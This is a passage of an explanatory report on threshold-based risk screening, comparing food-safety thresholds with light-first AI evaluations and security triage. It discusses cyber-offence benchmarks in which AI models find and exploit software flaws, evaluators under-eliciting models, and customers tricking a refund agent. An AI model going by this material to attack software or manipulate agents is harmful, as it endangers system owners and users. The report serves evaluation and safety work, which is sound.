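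The second question can be hard to answer without laboratory tests. Assessors look at similar chemicals and run computer models that predict DNA damage from a chemical's structure. More and colleagues recommend using at least two independent models. An assessor can also start by comparing the intake with the lowest threshold. If the intake is below 0.0025 µg, the substance passes even if it damages DNA, so the assessor doesn't need to answer the question.

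Toxins from *Alternaria* moulds are a recent example of substances that did not pass. EFSA's *Alternaria toxins in food and feed* (2026) concluded that five of the eight toxins it assessed can damage DNA. People's intake of some of them exceeded the threshold for DNA-damaging substances, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Articles Tagged with ''EFSA''* (2026).

Closer study sometimes shows that the generic limit was much too strict. In 2007, a batch of the HIV drug Viracept was found to contain ethyl methanesulfonate, a chemical known to damage DNA. The generic limit for drug impurities allowed 1.5 µg a day. Boobis and colleagues report that further tests found cells can repair the damage from low doses, and that researchers set a specific limit of 100 µg a day. This limit is about 67 times the generic one, even though it includes a safety factor of more than 10,000.

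### Chemicals that nobody may screen this way

EFSA doesn't apply the generic safe level to some groups of chemicals, however little of them people eat. One reason is that the databases contain too few similar substances. This rules out metals, other inorganic substances, proteins, nanomaterials, radioactive substances and organosilicon compounds.

The other reason to exclude a group is that its properties make the thresholds unsafe. Kroes and colleagues counted how many carcinogens in each structural group would exceed a one-in-a-million risk at the lowest threshold. All five aflatoxin-like compounds did, as did four of the five azoxy compounds and 47 of the 105 N-nitroso compounds. To cover these groups, they would have had to set a much lower threshold for every substance that might damage DNA, and far fewer substances would have passed. They instead excluded the most potent groups and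 kept the threshold where it was.

EFSA also excludes steroids, benzidines and chemicals that build up in the body, such as dioxins. People clear dioxins much more slowly than rats do, and the usual factor of ten for differences between species is too small to account for this.

Chemicals can also come off the list of exclusions. EFSA used to exclude hydrazines but now allows assessors to screen them, because only 2 of the 57 in the database exceed the accepted risk at the lowest threshold.

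### Why the intake must be a high estimate

The factor of 100 allows for differences between species and differences in sensitivity between people. It is not meant to cover people who eat more of a food than the assessor assumed. Suppose a Class III substance occurs in only one food, and the assessor assumes that people eat 100 grams of that food a day. If the food contains 900 µg of the substance per kilogram, their daily intake just reaches the threshold of 90 µg. Somebody who eats 300 grams a day takes in three times the threshold.

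More and colleagues therefore ask for an intake estimate from the upper end of the range. For long-term exposure, an assessor might combine the chemical's average concentration in a food with the amount eaten by a consumer at the 95th percentile. If there are too few data to calculate a percentile, the assessor can use the highest reported level.

Children need a separate estimate because they eat more for their weight than adults do. A 15 kg child who takes in 45 µg of a Class III substance each day gets 3 µg per kilogram, which is twice the threshold, even though 45 µg is only half the adult figure of 90 µg.

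Like the EPA's "high-end" exposure, such an intake estimate is conservative but not an upper bound. Some batches of food contain the substance at above-average concentrations. People may also absorb it through their skin or breathe it in, and assessors often lack data on these routes.

### What the threshold promises

Each of the three Cramer classes has an intake threshold. According to Kroes and colleagues, if the intake of a chemical is below the threshold for its class, there is a 95% probability that it is also below the safe level toxicologists would set if they had a long-term animal study of that chemical.

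This is weaker than the argument for bounded risks. Let U be the high estimate of intake, T the threshold for the class, and S the safe level that a full study of this chemical would give. The assessor reasons as follows:

If true intake ≤ U, U < T and T ≤ S, then true intake < S.

Nobody knows S, and the last condition, T ≤ S, fails for about one chemical in twenty. In Class III it fails for 24 of the 448 substances in the database. A perfect estimate of intake would not prevent these failures. An assessor who screens out 1,000 Class III chemicals, all with intakes just under the threshold, should expect about 50 of those intakes to exceed the chemical's own safe level, without being able to tell which ones.

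That doesn't mean 50 chemicals would make people ill. Even the most toxic of the 24 had a no-effect dose in animals about three times the threshold. People would have a safety margin of 3 to 90 instead of the usual 100. But a margin of three is small, since toxicologists normally allow a factor of ten just for the possibility that people are more sensitive than animals.

Munro and colleagues considered using the 1st percentile instead. The Class III threshold would then fall from 90 µg to 20 µg a day, only eight substances would lie below the percentile, and the smallest margin would rise from about 3 to 15. They kept the 5th percentile, partly because the no-effect doses were already cautious and partly because none of the 24 substances was a food additive or common food ingredient. They also argued that the change would not alter the margin much, which is hard to accept because the margin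 for the most toxic substance would be five times larger. The point about food additives is useful for screening flavourings, but less so for an unknown contaminant, which could well be a pesticide or a drug.

EFSA describes the chance of harm below the threshold in different ways. More and colleagues write that the probability is "low", while EFSA's glossary calls harm "extremely unlikely". The threshold's derivation supports "low" better.

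### If the new chemical is unlike the old ones

The 95% figure assumes that a new chemical resembles a random draw from its class in the database. *Development of a New Threshold of Toxicological Concern Database* notes that researchers have questioned whether the database's 613 substances represent chemicals used outside food.

The chemicals in the database are probably more dangerous than a typical new chemical, because they are not a random sample, and this bias may make the thresholds safer. Munro and colleagues point out that toxicologists often chose to test a substance because its structure looked suspicious. Boobis and colleagues report a similar pattern for carcinogens. Of 400 chemicals tested in US government programmes, 210 caused cancer, and researchers had picked 181 of those because they already suspected them.

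Defenders of the method have three further replies. The first is the exclusion list, which removes groups of chemicals that the data do not cover. The list works well for known groups, but toxicologists can't list a dangerous group that nobody has studied.

The second is the way chemicals are assigned to classes. Class III includes structures that give no strong reason to presume safety, so many unfamiliar chemicals get the strictest of the three class thresholds. Misplaced chemicals also seem to be rare. Kroes and colleagues found that only three of the 137 substances in Class I had a no-effect dose below the 5th percentile for Class II. However, assessors can disagree about a chemical's class. *Evaluating the consistency of judgments derived through both in silico and expert* points to vague terms in the Cramer questions, such as "common components of food". Such disagreements can matter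 because moving a chemical from Class III to Class I raises its threshold twentyfold.

The third reply is that researchers can extend the data. They have built new databases for industrial chemicals, and *Characterization of medical device constituents and development of duration-based non-cancer threshold of toxicological concern values* does the same for substances in medical devices. This is the most convincing reply because it tests the assumption instead of defending it.

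The data on carcinogens have had less attention. Boobis and colleagues found that nobody had updated the main database for almost a decade. They thought the threshold was still protective but wanted it reviewed because some of the assumptions behind it were out of date.

Other critics distrust the people who developed the method. PAN Europe's *EU Scientific Committees bend for industry in adopting TTC* (2012), a press release from a group that campaigns against pesticides, claimed that 77% of EFSA's working group on the method had links to industry. Employees of Nestlé and Coca-Cola helped write Kroes's paper. Companies save money when a chemical passes without tests. That is a good reason for outsiders to check the data, but it does not show that the thresholds are wrong.

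EFSA may soon revisit the method. In July 2026 a preliminary review found that the 2019 guidance needs revision, according to EFSA's *Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting* (2026). The final list of documents to revise is due in spring 2027.

### What a version for AI would need

Setting a generic safe level for AI systems would require a *reference set*, a collection of past systems with measurements of the harm each one did. The AI risk repository cannot serve as one because it does not record how often or how badly particular systems caused harm.

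Suppose the retailer with the refund agent had records from 60 similar agents at other shops, and wrongful refunds exceeded 0.5% of conversations at only three of them. The retailer would multiply 0.5% by a safety factor of ten and assume a rate of 5%. At 2,000 conversations a day and £50 per refund, wrongful refunds would cost £5,000 a day, half the retailer's limit of £10,000. The retailer could screen out the risk without studying its own agent.

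The calculation is easy, but the records would have to meet several conditions. Each shop would need a way to detect wrongful refunds, or a low figure might only mean that nobody had looked. Munro and colleagues addressed this problem by requiring most studies to find an effect at some dose.

The set would also have to be large enough to be likely to include some of the worst systems. With 59 unrelated systems, there is a 95% chance that at least one comes from the worst 5% of its class. With 28, the number of substances in Class II, the chance is only 76%. Many AI products run on the same few models and may share the same faults, so 60 refund agents might provide much less evidence than 60 chemicals.

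The safety factor would also need a basis. Toxicologists chose their factor of 100 to cover known kinds of variation, and a chemical does not become more toxic when people learn about it. But if customers shared a way to trick the refund agent, its failure rate could jump to 100%, which a factor of ten would not cover.

Finally, the organisation would need a rule for systems unlike any in the set. It could send any system with a tool, permission or ability that none of the reference systems had straight to deep evaluation. It could do the same for uses in which a single failure might be catastrophic, much as EFSA excludes the most potent carcinogens. This rule would still let a retailer screen an ordinary refund agent, but it would exclude most new frontier models from screening, because their developers build them to do things that earlier models could not.

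## The case for light tests first in AI evaluation

A developer without a reference set of similar models can still screen a new one by testing it directly, starting with easy tests and running harder ones only if the model does not clearly fail. Mougan and colleagues made a legal case for this order in *Science* in February 2026, after several developers had adopted something like it.

### What EU law asks of an evaluation

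Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks. But EU law also limits what a regulator may demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a required evaluation must pass three tests:

- It is *suitable* if it reveals at least a minimum amount about the risk in question.
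- It is *necessary* if no less burdensome evaluation would reveal as much.
- It is *balanced* if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

Mougan and colleagues judge an evaluation's suitability by whether it resembles real conditions, concerns the specific risk and follows sound measurement practice. It should also be sensitive, meaning that its scores change when models improve, because a test that every model passes or every model fails provides little information.

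The burden of an evaluation includes staff time, computing power, and intrusion, such as asking a developer to open up sensitive parts of a model or interrupt a service. The same evaluation can burden a small company much more than a large one.

The article's central idea is a chart of burden against effectiveness. Each testing method appears as a curve, because an evaluator can run it with more or fewer tasks and better or worse tools. An evaluation is necessary in the legal sense if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome. The necessary evaluations form what economists call a Pareto frontier.

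Suppose a quiz takes two staff days and scores 3 out of 10 for effectiveness, a set of practical tasks takes ten days and scores 6, a second set takes fifteen days and scores 5, and a study by outside experts takes sixty days and scores 9. The regulator may not require the second set of tasks, since the first set is more effective and takes less time. The other three options are on the frontier, so choosing between them means weighing effectiveness against staff time.

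How thoroughly a model should be tested depends on how dangerous it is, which the regulator does not yet know. Mougan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a light evaluation and doing more if the result is unclear, if the model gets nearly everything right, or if the risk looks higher than expected. Evaluators continue testing until they are confident enough in their estimate. Mougan and colleagues also use this approach to reconcile proportionality with the precautionary principle, both of which are binding in EU law.

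Nobody can yet draw the chart with real figures. Effectiveness is not a single number, because one evaluation may reveal more than another about one aspect of a risk and less about a different aspect. According to the article, how to measure it is still an open research problem. For now, a regulator can use the frontier to organise an argument but not to settle it.

### Three tests of hacking ability

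Mougan and colleagues illustrate the approach with an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests. In their example, a regulator would require the lightest, HonestCyberEval, by default and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

For *HonestCyberEval*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2024) used a version of the Nginx web server in which the organisers of a security competition had planted flaws. (Mavroudis also co-wrote the *Science* article.) For each of 14 flaws, they showed the model the faulty files, named the type of error to trigger, and gave it up to 15 attempts to write an input that triggered it. The test costs little to run. All 14 tasks cost $8.47 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $327.46 with GPT-4.5, the most expensive model they tried.

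*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. An agent must detect a new flaw, or exploit or repair a known one. Evaluators can make detection easier by giving the agent more information. Setting up so many systems takes much more work than running HonestCyberEval.

*CyberGym*, the third and largest test, contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In the main version, an agent receives a project's code and a written description of one of its flaws, and must produce an input that reproduces the flaw.

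| Test | Help given to the model | Published scores |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The faulty files and the type of error | 1 to 13 of 14 flaws, for models from May 2024 to February 2025 |
| BountyBench | Varies with the task | 32.5% to 67.5% on exploit tasks in May 2025 |
| CyberGym | A description of the flaw and the project's code | About 20% in June 2025, 83.1% in April 2026, 97% in August 2026 |

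HonestCyberEval can no longer screen out a leading model. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved 13 of the 14 tasks, and models have improved a great deal since. Mougan and colleagues do not say what score counts as a clear failure, but of the models Ristea and Mavroudis tested, only o1-mini came close to failing clearly, with one task solved. OpenAI's next small model, o3-mini, released less than five months later, solved ten.

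AI systems can now also solve most of CyberGym, the most demanding of the three tests. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, reports that the best single model solved 17.9% of the tasks when the test came out and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 83.1% ten months later. In August 2026, the security company TrendAI reached 97% with a purpose-built system (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had already called the test essentially saturated in June, because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw and the instructions do not make clear that only that flaw counts.

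A saturated screen is not dangerous in itself. If every leading model passes, they all go on to deeper evaluation, and the only loss is the small effort of running the screen. A model could also pass because it saw the answers in training, since the competition's organisers published the flaws and solutions. Both problems produce false alarms, but they don't cause the screen to miss a dangerous model. HonestCyberEval may still be useful for small or specialised models that could fail it.

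Saturation does more harm at the top of the ladder, where evaluators need a realistic estimate and have moved on to harder tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results for four tests of hacking ability, but not CyberGym. One of the four is ExploitGym, a follow-on to CyberGym that researchers built from 898 flaws that have since been repaired. A model must use a flaw to run code of its choice on the target, which is harder than making a program crash.

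*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released the same month, gives the model's score on ExploitGym as 42.4%. That understates the model's skill because, according to Epoch AI, the test's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow such an attack. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Both tests start from known flaws, but the scenario in the *Science* article also involves finding unknown ones. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

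### What a failed test shows

A light test can rule out a danger only if failing the test means the model cannot do the real task either. In the notation used for bounded risks, the test score is U, the pessimistic estimate, and the model's ability under real conditions is R. The estimate is pessimistic because the test gives the model help it would not have under real conditions. For example, a model that cannot exploit a flaw in a file it has been handed should do no better when it must first find the file among thousands.

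METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, splits this assumption into two conditions. First, the task must be a prerequisite for the dangerous ability, so that a model that cannot do the task very likely lacks the ability. Second, the model must still be unable to do the task after evaluators have made the kind of effort a malicious user might make, including training it further and giving it better tools.

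HonestCyberEval only partly meets the first condition. It is easier than a real attack because the model is told where to look. But it is also harder, because the model must write out the whole input itself and gets at most 15 attempts, while an attacker's agent could write a short program to generate and try thousands of inputs.

One task, which required a web address of more than 2,000 characters, shows how this can matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right part of the server and the right kind of address, but failed because its address had only about 260 characters. The instruction to keep inputs from getting too long may have contributed, although o1-preview succeeded with about 6,800 characters despite the same instruction. A person who saw the failed attempt could have finished the task in seconds.

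The second condition is also hard to meet. During the test, o1-preview refused some requests and later solved the same tasks. If Ristea and Mavroudis had allowed only one attempt per task, they would have recorded those refusals as failures, even though the model could solve the tasks. Evaluators often fail to draw out a model's best performance, which makes any estimate based on its score less reliable.

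The number of tasks also limits the conclusion. If a model fails all 14, and they are a random sample of similar flaws, it could still be able to exploit up to 19% of such flaws, at 95% confidence. That is not reassuring, because an attacker may need only one flaw that works. If the model failed all 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, the upper limit would be 0.2%.

Mougan and colleagues call real success after a clear failure "unlikely". Like the toxicologists' 95%, this is a claim about probability, but nobody has measured this one. To measure it, researchers would need to give many models both the light test and a realistic one, then count how many failed the first and passed the second. Until they do, a failed light test is good evidence about a weak model but poor evidence about one that nearly passed.

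### Light tests in the rules for developers

The EU included this approach in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. According to Mougan and colleagues' summary of Measure 1.2 in the safety and security chapter, developers must carry out more extensive evaluations depending on the results of "lighter-touch" ones. Full evaluations under the Code must target specific risk scenarios, be highly rigorous and match how people will use the model.

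A "lighter-touch" test takes less work, but it can either overstate or understate a model's risk. For example, an automated quiz with a badly worded prompt can make a model look safer than it is. A developer who wants a pessimistic first pass has to make that a separate requirement.

METR does add it. The template is for developers whose models are well behind the best, and it lets them skip intensive evaluation only while three conditions all hold:

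1. The model scores below set limits on benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and programming.
2. It scores well below both human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on cheap tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research.
3. Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any of these conditions fails, the developer must run fuller evaluations. The third condition catches a specialised model that might do badly on general tests but still be dangerous in biology. The developer also forecasts how much more training would take a model over the limits, so that it can anticipate the need for deeper tests.

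This screen is deliberately pessimistic because METR asks developers to set the limits low. How pessimistic it is in practice depends on numbers that the template leaves blank. On one test of laboratory protocols, the reference scores are 79% for human experts, 73.1% for o1-preview and 57.4% for the older GPT-4o. A limit just under o1-preview's score would pass models that a limit under GPT-4o's would stop. The higher limit would also break the template's rule, which refers to the leading models of early 2024, because OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

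The limits are based on a comparison with older models, much as a toxicological threshold is based on chemicals already tested. This makes the screen easy to apply, but it becomes stricter relative to the field as models improve. A developer far behind the leaders of 2026 may still be ahead of the leaders of early 2024, and would then have to do the fuller evaluations.

#### OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives

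OpenAI screens its leading models in a similar way. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model before release. The tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have a dangerous level of ability.

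An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. If the scores are below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

This first pass is partly pessimistic, since OpenAI tests models at their most powerful settings, with the best available tools, and uses versions that almost never refuse. The thresholds are less so, because OpenAI wants its evaluations to have both high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses). A deliberately pessimistic screen would allow many false alarms to avoid a miss.

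OpenAI also regards the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. This undermines the strict argument for screening, which requires a ceiling. The committee can allow for the gap in its decision, but the framework gives no figure for the allowance.

Under its framework, OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests are working, and similar checks would improve almost any screen. If the deep dives include some models that scored below the thresholds, they can reveal misses that nobody would otherwise find.

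For cybersecurity, deep evaluation now matters more than the first-pass screen. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher of the framework's two danger levels. Experts who tested it without its usual safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in well-defended browsers.

#### Anthropic's earlier policy

Anthropic used a different kind of first pass until it replaced version 2 of its policy with a third version. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, a preliminary assessment established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

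- On automated tests in areas related to the risks, the model showed an improvement equal to at least four times the "effective compute". This means that it had improved as much as it would have if Anthropic had used four times the computing power to train it.
- Six months' worth of further training and better methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Anthropic measured this by the calendar, because it had no better way to estimate the effect.

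The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior official, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. If neither condition applied and the officer did not order one, the model needed no further testing.

This check was quick but not pessimistic, because it measured how much a model had changed, not how dangerous it was. A model could pass with 3.9 times the effective compute of the last one comprehensively assessed, five months after that assessment. That was safe only if the earlier assessment had left enough room for such an improvement. Anthropic tried to leave that room by making the comprehensive assessment pessimistic. Staff had to forecast how results might improve before the next round and show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold without surprising advances. If they could not show this, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

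One sound feature of the comparison was that it always used the last model that had a *full* assessment, so small increases added up. Two successive models that each doubled the effective compute would together reach the fourfold trigger. If the comparison had been with the previous release, a developer could have kept doubling effective compute without ever triggering a full assessment.

Version 2.2 also contained a real rule-out test. Anthropic would conclude that a model could not automate AI research if it was shown to be unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The reasoning was that a system that could not do these tasks could not replace a researcher. The tasks were deliberately easier than automating AI research, as a pessimistic first pass requires.

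### First passes for single deployments

Light tests of ability are of little use to the retailer with the refund agent. Issuing a refund a customer is not owed takes no special skill, so no test could show that the agent cannot do it. Organisations that assess a single deployment usually ask instead what the system is allowed to do, what data it can reach and how bad the consequences could be.

An Australian government assessment tool for AI projects includes a first pass of this kind. An agency may skip the full assessment only if it rates every risk as low, so low ratings for minor risks cannot offset a higher rating for a serious one.

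The rule for combining the ratings is strict, but the first pass is pessimistic only if the assessors rate the risks pessimistically. If the retailer used the same rule, an assessor who relied on last year's logs might rate the risk of wrongful refunds as low, while one who assumed the worst would order a full assessment. The rule also doesn't add risks together.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents, with more detailed scoring. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the sensitivity of its data, how reversible its actions are and how many people it could harm. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, and so does full autonomy, where the user can only watch.

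Liu and colleagues give the example of a system that advises human decision-makers. Its average score of 1.42 would look low, but it may handle regulated data, such as medical records, and its score of 3 on that dimension puts it in the top tier. They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. This is sensible for a screen, because a system can cause serious harm through just one route.

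The average that the formula uses to separate medium risk from low is redundant. An agent is low-risk only if it scores 1 on everything, in which case its average is also 1, and any score of 2 makes it at least medium-risk. Apart from the rules on autonomy, the worst score alone determines the risk level.

ARC combines scores pessimistically, and the results reflect this. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues classify, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none is low-risk. A first pass that puts more than half of agents in the top tier will save little work if each of them needs a deep evaluation. ARC itself uses the tiers to assign controls, such as outside validation and continuous monitoring for the highest tier.

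The scores that go into the formula can still be too low. Under ARC's rubric, an agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3 for authority. Yet Liu and colleagues give the shopping and payments agent in their worked example a 1, the score for systems that only read or advise. Its average is 1.25, which puts it in the medium tier. Under their own rubric, it would be high-risk if it could complete payments by itself. The retailer's refund agent could be rated medium or high-risk, depending on how the assessor reads one line.

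Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that ARC assesses an agent at only one point in time, and they ask users to reassess an agent when its tools or uses change. They also give a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member. This prevents one dangerous agent from being overlooked in an otherwise safe group, but it does not add up the losses from all the agents in the group.

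## The case for ranking risks without dropping any: computer security

Most of the screens described so far assume that a risk stays the same size after an assessor drops it. People who defend computer systems cannot rely on that, because an attacker looks for whatever the defender has ignored. A common view in their field is that assessors may use a quick first pass to rank risks but should not use it to drop any.

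Suppose a company stops reviewing an old password-reset page because few attacks use it. Criminals who discover that nobody reviews the page then have a reason to attack it. In the notation used for bounded risks, R has risen because the assessor dropped the risk, and a U that was high enough at the first screen may now be too low.

Attackers can also make rare failures much more likely. If two independent safety devices each fail once in 1,000 uses, both will fail together by chance about once in a million uses, but an attacker who knows how to defeat both can do it every time.

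This argument is weaker against limits that software enforces, such as the retailer's daily cap on refunds, than against estimates based on customers' past behavior.

### Threat modelling and STRIDE

Defenders need a list of threats before they can rank them. *Threat modelling* means working out, usually from a diagram, how somebody might attack a system. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes a method with four steps:

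1. Draw the system's processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, and mark where the level of trust changes. A typical diagram has 10 to 150 parts.
2. List the threats to each part.
3. Choose a response to each threat.
4. Check that the diagram matches the finished code and that every threat has a response.

For the second step, Microsoft's engineers used a checklist called STRIDE. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as somebody else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). Using the checklist on the refund agent, the retailer would ask whether one customer could pose as another, or a cheat could delete the refund log. Microsoft had found that brainstorming left gaps and gave different results each time. Shostack does not claim that STRIDE suits everybody,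 since it focuses on the kinds of flaw that Microsoft issues updates to fix.

Under this method, a team should respond to every threat, preferably with a redesign or a protective measure. Accepting a threat without fixing it also counts as a response, but only if company policy allows it.

### Mozilla's half-hour assessment

A full threat model takes time, so Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, starts with a short meeting. Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment* describes a conversation of about 30 minutes, usually between a risk analyst and one person who knows the service. If the first meeting takes more than an hour, Mozilla considers it a failure. The analyst works through five steps:

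1. Record who owns the service, meaning the person who would decide to switch it off in an emergency.
2. Ask the owner what the service does and how it works.
3. List all the data that the service can touch, including data it does not store, and classify how confidential each type is.
4. Imagine that all the data becomes public, that the data is wrong, and that the service is unavailable. For each case, rate the worst harm to reputation, productivity and finances.
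5. Agree on recommendations.

The ratings are low, medium, high and maximum. Coverage in the technical press counts as high, and coverage in the mainstream news counts as maximum. A problem is rated low if it occupies a small team for less than a day and maximum if it takes more than a week. If any rating is high or maximum, the analyst proposes a fuller threat model and a penetration test, in which testers try to break in.

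The assessment is pessimistic about impact and mostly ignores likelihood, types of attacker and existing protections. If people spend more than a minute explaining why something could never happen, the analyst should move the discussion on. Mozilla's *Assessing Security Risk* explains that likelihood is hard to judge and changes quickly as people discover flaws and reconfigure systems. Leaving likelihood out has much the same effect as setting the probability to 1 in a bounding analysis.

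The meeting could have helped the retailer that listed wrongful refunds but forgot about a data leak. When an analyst asks what would happen if all the data became public, someone will mention customers' addresses, even if everyone came to discuss refunds.

Some of Mozilla's advice is less pessimistic. Mozilla advises analysts to skip financial harm when it is hard to define, whereas a cautious assessor would assume that it is large. A team whose service is rated low still gets recommendations and can repeat the exercise whenever the service changes. But the guide sets no date for a repeat, so the service could go years without another assessment.

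### FIPS 199 and the highest rating

US federal agencies rate whole computer systems under FIPS 199, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency considers three kinds of failure: a loss of confidentiality, of integrity (the data is wrong or somebody has altered it) and of availability. It then rates the system as follows:

1. List the types of information in the system.
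2. Rate the harm from each kind of failure, for each type of information, as low, moderate or high.
3. Give the whole system the highest rating that appears anywhere.

Knox Systems' *FIPS 199* cites NIST's example of records from police investigations, which rate high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. Any system that holds these records is high-impact, even if everything else in it is harmless. ARC treats AI agents in much the same way.

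The standard is pessimistic because it assumes that the failure happens and then takes the highest rating, but the individual ratings may be less pessimistic. In the definitions reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *FIPS 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2019), a low rating means that a failure "could be expected to have" a limited adverse effect. An assessor could read that as asking for a best estimate of the harm rather than the worst case.

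The rating does not account for likelihood or for an attacker's choices. An attacker may break into a low-rated system because it is connected to a high-rated one, and an assessor who looks only at the data in the low-rated system will miss that risk.

Agencies choose a system's security controls based on its category, according to Ross in *New FISMA Standards and Guidelines*. A low-rated system gets fewer controls than a high-rated one, but it still gets some.

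### Ranking flaws by severity

Security teams do much of their ranking on individual software flaws. Public catalogues list known flaws, most with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects how much damage a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could use it, which depends on factors such as whether the attack works over a network or needs a password. Scorers should assume a reasonable worst case for the damage, but they do not estimate how likely an attack is.

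In the simplest form of triage, a team looks up each flaw's score, fixes those at or above a cutoff such as 7, and leaves the rest for later. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, a 2019 conference talk by Roytman and Jacobs, showed that, for each flaw fixed, this works little better than picking flaws at random. Attackers had exploited about 5.5% of all the flaws in the data, and about 5% to 7% of those that scored 7 or more. The cutoff also missed between 35% and 55% of the exploited flaws.

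A newer paper, *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026), tested which flaws a team would catch if it could study only 5% of them. It compared CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance of an attack. Martinuz and Ceravolo reconstructed each flaw's scores from 30 days after its publication, then checked which flaws joined the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

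| | Published March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws the team could study | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later listed as exploited | 40 | 11 |
| Caught with CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Caught with EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% of the 2025 flaws would have included about two of the 40 exploited ones, so CVSS was only slightly better than chance. Part of the problem is that CVSS has too few distinct scores. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for the last 1,678 places. Depending on how the team broke the tie, it would have caught between three and nine exploited flaws.

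Another 6,750 flaws in that group had no usable CVSS score, and the ranking put them last. Six of the 40 exploited flaws were among them. A pessimistic first pass would have put unscored flaws at the top, since nobody had shown that they were minor.

The test relied on the government's catalogue, which does not include every exploited flaw, and the comparison left out 92 flaws from the 2025 group that were already listed there by day 30. The early 2026 result is based on only 11 cases, and a different way of breaking ties could have reversed it.

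### What EPSS and SSVC change

EPSS is a machine-learning model that estimates, each day, the probability that somebody will exploit each catalogued flaw within the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists some of its inputs, including the flaw's age, mentions of it online and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. The model does not estimate how much harm an attack would do or account for a particular organisation's defences.

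Its developers reported in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) that the third version could cut the effort of patching critical flaws to one-eighth of that under a comparable CVSS strategy. In the 2025 test above, the fourth version caught about three times as many exploited flaws as CVSS but missed 24 of the 40.

EPSS produces a best estimate, so a low score does not set an upper bound on the risk. Martinuz and Ceravolo follow one flaw published on 19 December 2025. Its EPSS probability was 3.5% after a week and 63.8% by day 30. Over the same period, its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 because NIST had published its own rating, and the flaw dropped out of the top 5% by severity. In March, the government listed it as exploited. A team that had stopped evaluating the flaw because of its day-30 severity score would have missed it.

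The choice of ranking system can greatly change which flaws a team puts first. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports that Koscinski and colleagues ranked 600 Microsoft flaws with four systems, and only five flaws made the top 100 in all four.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In the version that Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* describes, an assessor answers four questions:

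- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do it?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would they gain partial or total control?
- How much would it harm the organisation's mission or people's well-being?

The answers to SSVC's questions lead to one of three instructions: track, attend or act. Even under "track", the mildest, the team keeps watching the flaw. Unlike CVSS, SSVC takes current attacks into account, and unlike EPSS, it considers what the affected system is for.

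In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to use a similar decision tree. CISA (2026) bases the priority of each fix on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited ones, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Minimus' *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* points out that the CVSS score is not used.

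### Why Microsoft moved away from DREAD

Microsoft once scored threats in its threat models with a method called DREAD. An engineer rated each threat from 0 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then combined the five ratings. A team might decide to fix every threat with an average rating above 6.5.

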